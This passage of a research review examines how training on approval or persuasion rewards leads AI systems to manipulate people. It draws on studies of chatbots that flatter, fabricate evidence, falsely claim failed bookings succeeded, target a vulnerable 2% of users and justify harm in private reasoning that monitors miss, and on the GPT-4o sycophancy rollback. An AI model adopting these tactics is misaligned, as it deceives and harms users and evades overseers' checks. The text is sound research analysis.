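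A player that responds to its opponent is also easier to steer. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained programs against a varied pool of opponents until they could work out during play whom they were facing and adapt. That left them open to extortion, in which an opponent plays so that their best response is to give in. When two programs that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. An extorter could not have steered a program that ignored its opponent, just as a prosecutor could not sway a judge who ignored all evidence.

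### Representation, objective and permitted channels

Defenders of the participant attitude can reply that none of these systems treats anyone as an agent in Strawson's sense. LOLA models its opponent as a learner in order to influence what it learns, much as a con artist studies a victim's hopes in order to exploit them. Taking the participant attitude means accepting limits on how one may influence someone, and a system can get better at predicting people without accepting any such limits.

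 The reply is sound, and it shows that the phrase "treating the user as an agent" can refer to three separate design choices:

- **Representation** is what the system's model says about the person, such as whether she has goals, weighs evidence or learns.
- **The objective** is what the system earns reward for.
- **Permitted channels** are the means by which the system may influence her.

The prosecutor's case allows each to vary while the others stay the same. The judge is rational in every row below.

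| Prosecutor's model of the judge | His reward | Investigations he may use | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She believes any report | Convictions | Any | 0% | 70% |
| She is rational | Convictions | Any | 60% | 70% |
| She is rational | Correct verdicts | Any | 30% | 100% |
| She is rational | Convictions | Only those that reveal the truth | 30% | 100% |

In the first row, the prosecutor designs an investigation that always points to guilt, and the judge ignores it. Giving him an accurate model of how she reasons raises his conviction rate from zero to 60%. Changing either his reward or the methods he is allowed to use lets her learn the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper shows that full disclosure is best for a persuader whose payoff is a convex function of the other person's beliefs. The third row is an example, because a prosecutor who wants correct verdicts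 does better the more certain the judge is.

Kamenica (2019) separates three ways to influence someone: changing her incentives, making an action easier for her, and giving her information. A rule that allowed only the third channel could still lead to the second row, where the prosecutor tells nothing but the truth. To protect the judge, the rule also has to cover how the prosecutor selects the information. It shouldn't ban selection entirely, because that would stop the assistant from shortening the programmer's list.

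How a system represents people still matters for enforcing such rules. Suppose a designer forbids a feed to gain clicks by exploiting Ana's tiredness. A model that records only which items she clicks on can't distinguish a click she would stand by from one she made only because she was tired. A model of her reasons might, so it could help the designer apply the rule, but it would also help a feed without the rule find her weak moments. The boundary between restricting objectives and restricting channels of influence can also blur. For example, a path-specific objective discourages influence through a person's preferences by not rewarding it, but leaves that channel open.

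### Varying the model and holding the reward fixed

An experiment could test how much the representation matters by training systems that differ only in how they model the user. The closest experiment so far is *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025), which trained small language models to change people's opinions, with another language model playing the listener. The listener rated its agreement with a claim and with the opposite claim, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a score from 0 to 100. They rewarded the persuader for raising that score.

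One version learned from this reward alone. Another had the same persuasion reward and two additional aids. It listed likely objections to the claim, and a separate predictor estimated how strongly the listener held each one. Averaged over three sets of topics and three listeners, the results were:

| Base model of the persuader | Shift in agreement without a model of the listener | Shift with one |
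|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 14.60 | 17.48 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 21.76 | 24.35 |

The version with a model of the listener did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. The Qwen persuader did slightly worse with the model when it faced a Llama listener, whose attitudes the predictor had not learned from. Against the listener used in training, the shift was 14.7 with neither aid, 11.9 with only the list of objections, and 19.2 with both the list and the predicted attitudes. The improvement seems to have come from knowing which objections this particular listener held. The listener model's advantage grew in longer conversations and reached 10.6 points by the tenth turn.

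Information about the listener did not make the Qwen model more persuasive before training, when its average shift was 8.4 without the information and 8.2 with it. The model had to learn how to use the information from the persuasion reward. This is consistent with the prosecutor example, where an accurate picture of the judge is useful to the prosecutor because of what he wants from her.

The trained persuader with both aids used common ground, concessions and answers to objections more than the untrained model did, and used emotional and social appeals less. These findings seem to favor agent models, but the change could come from the training, the model of the listener or both. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the version trained without the aids argued in the same way.

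Their experiment also rewards the persuader directly for changing minds, so the persuader has an incentive to influence the listener whatever it knows about them. A more informative test would reward something a system can get with or without changing the user, such as her approval or her clicks. Researchers could train one system with a model of her beliefs and reasons and another without it, then train both again with a reward based on the goals she started with. They could also add a condition that forbids the system from hiding relevant information. In each condition, they would measure how far her preferences moved from a no-action baseline and whether the change lasted after she learned how the system had chosen what to show her.

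No published experiment appears to have tested whether a richer model of the user reduces unwelcome influence while the reward stays at clicks. If it did, that would be good evidence that a richer model protects people by itself. The persuasion experiment and the assistive bandit suggest that it does not, since the better model produced more persuasion when the reward was persuasion and more help when the reward was the person's own payoff.

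## What dialogue systems learn when trained on people's reactions

A feed can influence its reader only by choosing what to show, whereas a chatbot can flatter, argue or lie in a single reply. Several research groups have trained chatbots to win people's approval or change their beliefs, and then examined what the chatbots learned to say. In most of these experiments, a language model plays the user, as part of the chatbot's environment.

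### Approval from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the first detailed experiment of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They were concerned with *gameable feedback*, approval that a system can obtain by harmful means such as flattery, concealment or pressure.

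In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and a language model rated its replies as those users would. The researchers then retrained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used the new version in the next round. They stopped when ratings no longer rose. Their training method, KTO, needs only individual conversations labelled good or bad, the kind of feedback companies get from users for free.

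The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and approves of support for it | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
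| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and has a good experience if he does | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well in nearly all the therapy and booking conversations, and the training method found new behaviour only by sampling replies at random. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

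A short horizon would not have prevented most of this. The therapy and politics conversations contained only one reply, so the chatbot had no later reward to plan for. The user's tastes did not have to change either, since a user who already wanted encouragement approved of getting it. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour feedback "gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. The advice setting comes closest to tampering, because the chatbot's reply changes what the user does, and the user's experience of doing it raises later ratings. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbots were not much more harmful than before, which the researchers attribute to a weak training method.

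### When 2% of users are vulnerable

Williams and colleagues split their simulated therapy users into two groups, because it is unrealistic to assume that everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot rewards it for encouraging a relapse. Gameable users approved of harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users were independent and approved of sound advice.

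When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and continued to give everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the user descriptions no longer included the fact that these users were gullible, because it could tell the groups apart by some other consistent difference.

An invented example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose gameable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while for everyone else the rates are 10% and 70%.

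| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the gameable 2% | 70.4% |

If the chatbot couldn't tell the groups apart, it would earn the most approval by giving everyone sound advice. Once it can, it gains 1.2 percentage points by exploiting the gameable users. Better information about users makes the harmful policy worthwhile here, which counts against the hope that a richer model of people protects them when the reward stays the same.

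Paid raters are harder to single out in this way because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the particular person who will rate its reply.

### Why tests and filters failed

Williams and colleagues tested the trained chatbots for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, using standard tests. Scores often barely changed, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the trained chatbot was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. Its harmful replies depended on cues about the user that the test questions didn't contain.

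They then tried adding publicly available safety data to each round of training. Even at three-quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the test scores, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

Filtering the conversations before training worked better. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove those it judged harmful. They tried filters based on a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, as well as a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every case.

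In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Travellers put off a trip this way may never find out why, though they would discover a false confirmation when they had no ticket. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

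Developers may not catch the problem by reading the chatbot's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy chatbot to reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. Training had never rewarded the reasoning itself, so the chatbot had carried the justification over from what it learned to say. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Even if it does, a monitor that looked only for hostile intentions would usually have missed the harmful encouragement.

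### Rewarding a prosecutor for changing beliefs

Rewarding approval rewards influence indirectly. Two years later, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models directly for changing a listener's belief. They used records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with 1,121 for training and 100 for testing.

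A small Qwen3 model plays the prosecutor and has a list of evidence that the juror cannot see. It presents three arguments, and after each one a larger Qwen model, playing the juror, reports the probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is

μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f

where μ₀ is the juror's starting belief, μ₃ is her belief after the third argument, and f is a score for following the required format. The instructions tell the prosecutor to be honest, but nothing in the reward depends on honesty.

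Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor can check whether the prosecutor has invented any. Wei and colleagues used a language model as the auditor and sorted the prosecutor's tactics into 42 strategies. They classed 31 strategies, including logical argument and storytelling, as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned ones either distort the facts or put pressure on the listener, for example by telling her what she ought to believe. Human reviewers checked 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on misaligned strategies.

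The main results come from trials with a stubborn juror who starts out 10% sure of guilt. After 100 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised her belief by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 before training. The 8-billion-parameter version's average rose from 37 points to 86. Both left her about 96% sure of guilt on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by over 25%. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence.

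After training, nearly every trial before the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% before a neutral juror who started at 50%. Training also increased fabrication in conversations the model had not trained on, in which a seller tries to interest a buyer in a house or a nutritionist gives advice. In these conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many false claims as it had before training.

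But the juror was unusually easy to fool. She is told that the prosecutor may leave evidence out, but that whatever he reveals "is always true". This guarantee, which a real juror would not have, makes fabrication a dependable way to earn reward. The juror in the experiment is also much more trusting than the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion example, who knows the prosecutor's method and takes it into account. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what training produces when lying works than of how often lying works on people.

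### Which tactics the reward favoured

To find out whether the reward favoured misaligned strategies in particular, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations in which the models received different instructions, including orders to use only one strategy. A simple comparison would be misleading, because a prosecutor with a strong case may use different tactics from one with a weak case. They therefore adjusted the juror's final belief y in each conversation:

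ỹ = y − (effect of the model and instructions) − (effect of the case)

They made the same adjustment to the record of whether the prosecutor used a strategy, then correlated the two adjusted figures. A positive correlation means the juror tended to be surer of guilt when the prosecutor used that strategy, after allowing for the case, the model and the instructions.

Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe had some of the highest correlations, and training increased these tactics the most. Logical argument also had a positive correlation, as did *anchoring*, which means offering an early piece of information as a reference point. Honest persuasion worked too, but the reward didn't favor it over deception. These correlations don't establish how much each strategy contributed, partly because prosecutors often combine strategies.

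Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model playing the prosecutor could recognise its fabricated claims as false. They took 100 of these claims from each of three stages of training and asked the version of the model from each stage whether they were true. They call a false claim *deception* if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support it and *hallucination* if it doesn't. Claims fabricated later in training were easier to recognise as false. But later versions of the model were worse at recognising any given set of claims as false, and all versions did worse when answering mid-trial as the prosecutor.

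They conclude that fabrication comes from both sources. Every claim in the test was false, however, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would appear to have become worse at telling true claims from false ones. The distinction also matters less to the juror, who ends up with the same false belief either way.

### Remedies for the prosecutor

Wei and colleagues added a second training task that taught the prosecutor to recognise unsupported claims, which should help if it fabricates because it can't recognise them. The task used true and false statements matched for length and style. The model became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but it used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

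Before persuasion training began, telling the model which strategies were forbidden reduced misaligned strategies by only 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. A set of 614 demonstration conversations without misaligned strategies helped more, with reductions of 45% and 16% when the demonstrations came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. But once the researchers rewarded the model for persuasion alone, it soon went back to misaligned strategies, sometimes after writing in its reasoning that they were forbidden.

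The lasting improvements came from changing the reward. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a trial, so using one was worthwhile only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3. They combined this penalty with the list of forbidden strategies and trained for 200 steps, with these results:

| Preparation before training | Change in misaligned strategies (4B / 8B) | Change in belief shift (4B / 8B) |
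|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| Demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

Combining guidance, clean demonstrations and penalties gave the best results and brought these small models to a balance between persuasion and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, and the ranking of remedies was similar when a different language model played the juror. However, the combination increased persuasiveness less than training without the penalty, which had raised the belief shift by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one.

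The penalty reduced pressure tactics more than it reduced distortion, possibly because it applies only once per trial to each kind of strategy. A prosecutor that has already invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without further penalty. Penalising every false claim would close this gap. The same language model also acted as juror, as the auditor that set the penalties and as the auditor that measured the results, so a prosecutor could have learned to avoid that auditor's notice as well as to behave better. The human check reduces this concern because it included some conversations from penalised models, but it was small.

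These remedies help show whether manipulation depends on what a system knows or on what it is rewarded for. Neither knowing which claims were false nor knowing the rules stopped the prosecutor from making false claims. Penalizing it for breaking the rules made a large difference, but someone had to decide in advance which forms of persuasion were acceptable.

### Biased ratings and dishonesty elsewhere

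Feedback from one kind of conversation might also affect a chatbot's honesty in others. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated about 20,000 conversations between an AI therapist and users who were either benign or biased towards unhealthy choices. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the conversations that users had rated most highly, then tested it separately for deception.

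Hu and colleagues report that training on ratings from a population with only 10% biased users noticeably increased deception, from 26.9% in the untrained model to 30.5%. The fairer comparison is with a model trained the same way on ratings from benign users alone, which had a rate of 27.9%, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 180 questions, so the difference is four or five answers and could easily be due to chance. With 20% biased users, the rate was 28.8%, lower than with 10%.

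The rate reached 36.5% when every user was biased, but this was still less than two standard errors above the model trained on benign users. A second training method, which also used badly rated conversations, produced a smaller rise, to 32.2%. When 5% of users were biased, scores on a different test of honesty under pressure fell from 47.8 to 44.9 with one method and from 48.0 to 41.4 with the other. The results suggest that bad feedback may spread dishonesty beyond the conversations it came from, but they don't establish that a 10% minority is enough to cause this. The targeting experiment is stronger evidence that small minorities matter, because it measured harmful behavior in the conversations where those users had rewarded it.

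### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably eager to please. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

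OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

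The checks before release failed in much the same way as the tests in the simulated experiment. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reaction. That reaction was closely related to the one OpenAI had used to train the model, so the trial was a poor way to catch a model that had learned to please users.

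OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the ratings caused. After the withdrawal, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that users come to resent, just as a longer horizon protects Ben from clickbait, but not with flattery that makes people both more dependent on the chatbot and more satisfied with it.

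### What other companies have disclosed

In a cleaner experiment published by Meta, Han and colleagues compared three versions of Meta AI that differed only in how much weight training gave to heart reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

The version with the most weight on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and this version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still talking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. This version asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts, and its helpfulness score in earlier tests had fallen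 by 16%.

Repeated goodbyes are a nuisance and hardly count as manipulation, but they show that a chatbot trained on real people's reactions can learn to produce whatever tends to accompany approval, without doing the thing people approve of. More worryingly, the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. To compensate, Han and colleagues relied on separate rewards for safety and helpfulness.

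*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot that Meta optimises for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One version had a 70.7% win rate according to a model that predicts people's preferences, but actual engagement fell. The developers now aim to keep that win rate below 65% to avoid exploiting the model's mistakes. This limit protects the company from a chatbot that only seems engaging, but a chatbot that increased engagement by making lonely people depend on it could stay well within the limit.

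In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for conversations with Claude that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had already rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

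Ratings were also above average when the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or judgements in ways that went against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. People seem to penalise a chatbot only for harm they notice, so training on their ratings doesn't teach it to avoid harm they miss.

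The study can't show that people preferred the harmful part of a conversation, because each rating covers the whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Someone who asks for help writing a message to a partner may be grateful for the wording whether or not it reflects what they feel.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and let the preference model choose among up to 32 replies to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked without it. Using a broader standard than raw approval seems to have removed most of the bias towards harmful replies, but it didn't create a bias against them.

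### Whether simulated users are good enough

One objection to the experiments with simulated users is that they did not manipulate any real people. A language model followed instructions to reward certain replies, and the chatbot learned which replies those were. Different instructions would have produced different behaviour, just as the rules for polarisation determined what simulated news feeds learned.

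Recent comparisons support part of this objection. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models simulating users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback than the people, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users poorly estimate how well an assistant performs with real users and can hide differences between demographic groups.

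The direction of the resulting bias is less clear. A simulated user that is too easily pleased might approve of flattery that a person would see through, which would exaggerate the danger. But if it approves of everything, honest replies get the same reward as flattery, so training does little to favour either. The comparisons also involved practical tasks, so they provide little evidence about how someone in distress would rate a therapy chatbot.

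Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users needn't be typical, because a chatbot may learn to single out the people who reward harmful replies even if there are only a few of them. This is a good answer to the complaint that most people would not behave like the simulated users, but it requires that the vulnerable 2% reward harm consistently and that the chatbot be able to recognise them. The simulated users met both conditions far better than real people would, since a single set of instructions governed how all the gameable ones gave feedback. Real vulnerable people differ from one another and rate few of their conversations. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can collect enough ratings to find a faint pattern.

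They also point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which tested real people and found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead raters about factual and programming questions. They observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. The timing and the behaviour fit their account, but individual cases can't show that the training was responsible.

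The objection is weaker when developers themselves train on simulated users, as many now do. A chatbot that learns to deceive simulated customers may also deceive real ones, even if real customers would not have rewarded the deception. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes simulated users as too predictable and cooperative, and examines how the choice of simulator affects a trained assistant's work with people. Researchers could use the same method to test whether that choice also affects the assistant's honesty.

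Evidence from real users supports the premise of the simulations. People sometimes approve of replies that may harm them, and training on their approval changes how chatbots behave. The most alarming result, that a chatbot would learn to pick out vulnerable people and treat them worse, remains unproven for ordinary feedback from real users.

### An experiment that could settle it

A company could test whether real user feedback teaches a chatbot to target vulnerable people without exposing anyone to a harmful chatbot. Using ratings it has already collected, it could train two private copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward includes those ratings. Researchers would then give both copies pairs of requests that were identical except for details about the user, such as signs of loneliness or heavy reliance on the chatbot. If the copy trained on ratings gave worse advice when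 the user seemed vulnerable, and the other copy didn't, real feedback would have produced the targeting. Training a third copy on simulated ratings would show whether simulated feedback leads to the same result.

This would cover only one round of training, because the ratings come from conversations with older models. To study repeated rounds, researchers would need volunteers and a subject where mistakes do little damage and are easy to check, such as advice on which headphones to buy. They could randomly assign people to versions of the chatbot trained with different weights on ratings, count false claims, and ask for a second rating after telling each person what the chatbot had got wrong or left out. The drop between the two ratings would show how much of the original approval had depended on the person not knowing about those errors and omissions.

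Such a trial would have to identify in advance who might be vulnerable. Suppose that training on ratings raises the rate of misleading replies from 1% to 5% for 2% of users and leaves it at 1% for everyone else. The overall rate then rises only to 1.08%. With one conversation per person, a trial that measured only the overall rate would need about 250,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Comparing only the vulnerable users would take about 280 of them in each group, or roughly 14,000 people per group if the trial recruited from the general population and sorted them afterwards.

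## Whether recommenders in use change what people want

Suppose Ana, the reader whose taste an outrage feed can narrow, clicks on more outrage items this month than last. Someone might conclude that the feed changed her behaviour, that it changed what she wants, or that it changed her because doing so served its objective. To show a change in behaviour, researchers can randomly assign people to different feeds and count clicks. But Ana may click on more outrage simply because she sees more of it, so showing a change in preferences or beliefs requires a measure that doesn't depend on her current feed, such as a survey. To show that the system changed her because doing so served its objective, researchers would have to show that it would have treated her differently if it couldn't change her.

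### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to go to bed by showing them videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped once a user had one reminder in their feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others during the week of the campaign and for eight weeks afterwards.

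During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. The boost caused only about 16% of the treated group to see a reminder, so if the whole effect came through those people, their late-night use nearly doubled. Overall use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six more weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

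Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it got few responses that could correct the mistake. When the boost showed these people a celebrity, they responded, and the system updated its estimate of what they liked. As evidence, Luo and colleagues found that the mix of recommendations was still different after the boost ended, and that the categories most closely associated with celebrity videos tended to gain the most. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking system doesn't control, did not change, which counts against the idea that the celebrities simply made people like the platform more.

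The experiment is strong evidence that a brief change to a feed can alter behaviour for weeks, but the explanation is less certain. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations for games rose by 3.9%, while the share for celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%, which is odd if the system had detected a taste for celebrities. Treated users were also watching more at night, when people may prefer different things, so some of the change in the mix could be due to the time of day.

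In this account, the system detected an interest that people already had. The same records would also fit an account in which the reminder gave people a new taste or got them into the habit of staying up, because a recommender learns about new and old tastes from the same clicks. Luo and colleagues split the number of videos people watched into the number recommended and the fraction of those that people chose to watch. The fraction rose in almost every category. It could have risen because the system chose better videos within each category or because viewers became less choosy.

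People at the platform, not the recommender, chose to run the campaign, and their stated aim was to reduce late-night use. The extra viewing is therefore not evidence that the recommender set out to change anyone.

### Feeds and political attitudes

Political opinions are easier to study than tastes in video because researchers can ask about them outside the feed. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), from GWU's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, summarises one of these studies, which replaced the usual ranking with chronological order. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social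 media polarizes us overblown* describes similar results from showing people fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources. When published in 2023, these studies suggested that feed algorithms had little effect on people's politics.

Three later experiments found effects. Gauthier and colleagues studied 4,965 American users of X in summer 2023, when people could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

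*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a browser extension reordered the feed algorithm's output. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and the extension moved posts that expressed at least four of them down or up the feed. *Science* published the study in 2025.

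In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, another also moved insults and outrage down, and a third added news from credible sources. The other two replaced some political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them.

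| Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| X, algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected | No significant change |
| X, hostile posts moved down | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | No significant change |
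| X, hostile posts moved up | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party | No significant change |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, five alternative rankings | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap in warmth between own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.20, X up 0.32 |

The degrees come from a scale on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a party from 0 to 100. In the last experiment, a broader index of hostility between the parties fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone at the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The index was one of ten main outcomes, of which three changed significantly, so the result deserves some caution. Switching on X's algorithm had a larger effect. Among people who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those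 who stayed on the chronological feed.

### Why the 2020 studies found so little

Gauthier and colleagues explain the earlier null results by arguing that turning an algorithm off leaves some of its influence in place, because people still see the accounts it led them to follow. In their experiment, people who switched to X's algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. At the end, the researchers looked at what these people's *chronological* feeds would have contained, and posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common there than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The Facebook and Instagram users in the 2020 studies had used algorithmic feeds for years before researchers removed them.

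The explanation is plausible, but only 24% of the X users had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, and they may have been unusual in ways that made them easier to influence. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics didn't remove the difference between switching on and switching off. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the influence of traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

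The newer findings also conflict with the older ones less than they seem to. Hostility between parties didn't change in the 2020 studies or when Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on. It did change when researchers altered how much hostile or constructive content people saw, which is a more direct treatment than showing posts in chronological order. The 2020 results are good evidence that removing an algorithm for a few months has little effect on attitudes, but much weaker evidence about what the algorithm did before then.

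All three later experiments measured attitudes while the altered feed was still running or within about a day after it ended, so they don't show how long the changes last. Some changes were brief. Moving hostile posts down the feed made people report less anger while scrolling, but the difference was gone by the final survey.

### Whether the political changes pay

If a system gained by making people more hostile, removing hostile posts should eventually reduce engagement. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to such posts by 91% and found no significant loss. They also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. But their experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss. The reshare rate fell from 0.74% to 0.46% when hostile posts moved down and rose from 0.52% to 1.07% when they moved up, though neither difference was statistically significant.

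The increase in time on X under the alternative rankings is more surprising. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't necessarily the one that produces the most engagement. If so, some of the harm that feeds do may not benefit the company. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and time on the site differs from the mix of predicted likes, replies and other actions that X's ranking rewards.

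An experiment on Bluesky avoids the uncertainty about what the ranking rewards, because this smaller network lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University (2026), researchers assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. *Detox for Social Media*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, relative to the chronological feed. It also found that the engagement feed made people worse at judging social norms. A more diverse feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment.

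The Bluesky result links the increase in outrage to the feed's objective, because the researchers knew what their feed was ranking for. It doesn't show that a platform gains from users' distorted ideas about social norms. The engagement feed could have promoted outrage because people already responded to it, and distorted their ideas about norms as a by-product.

### What people click and what they say they want

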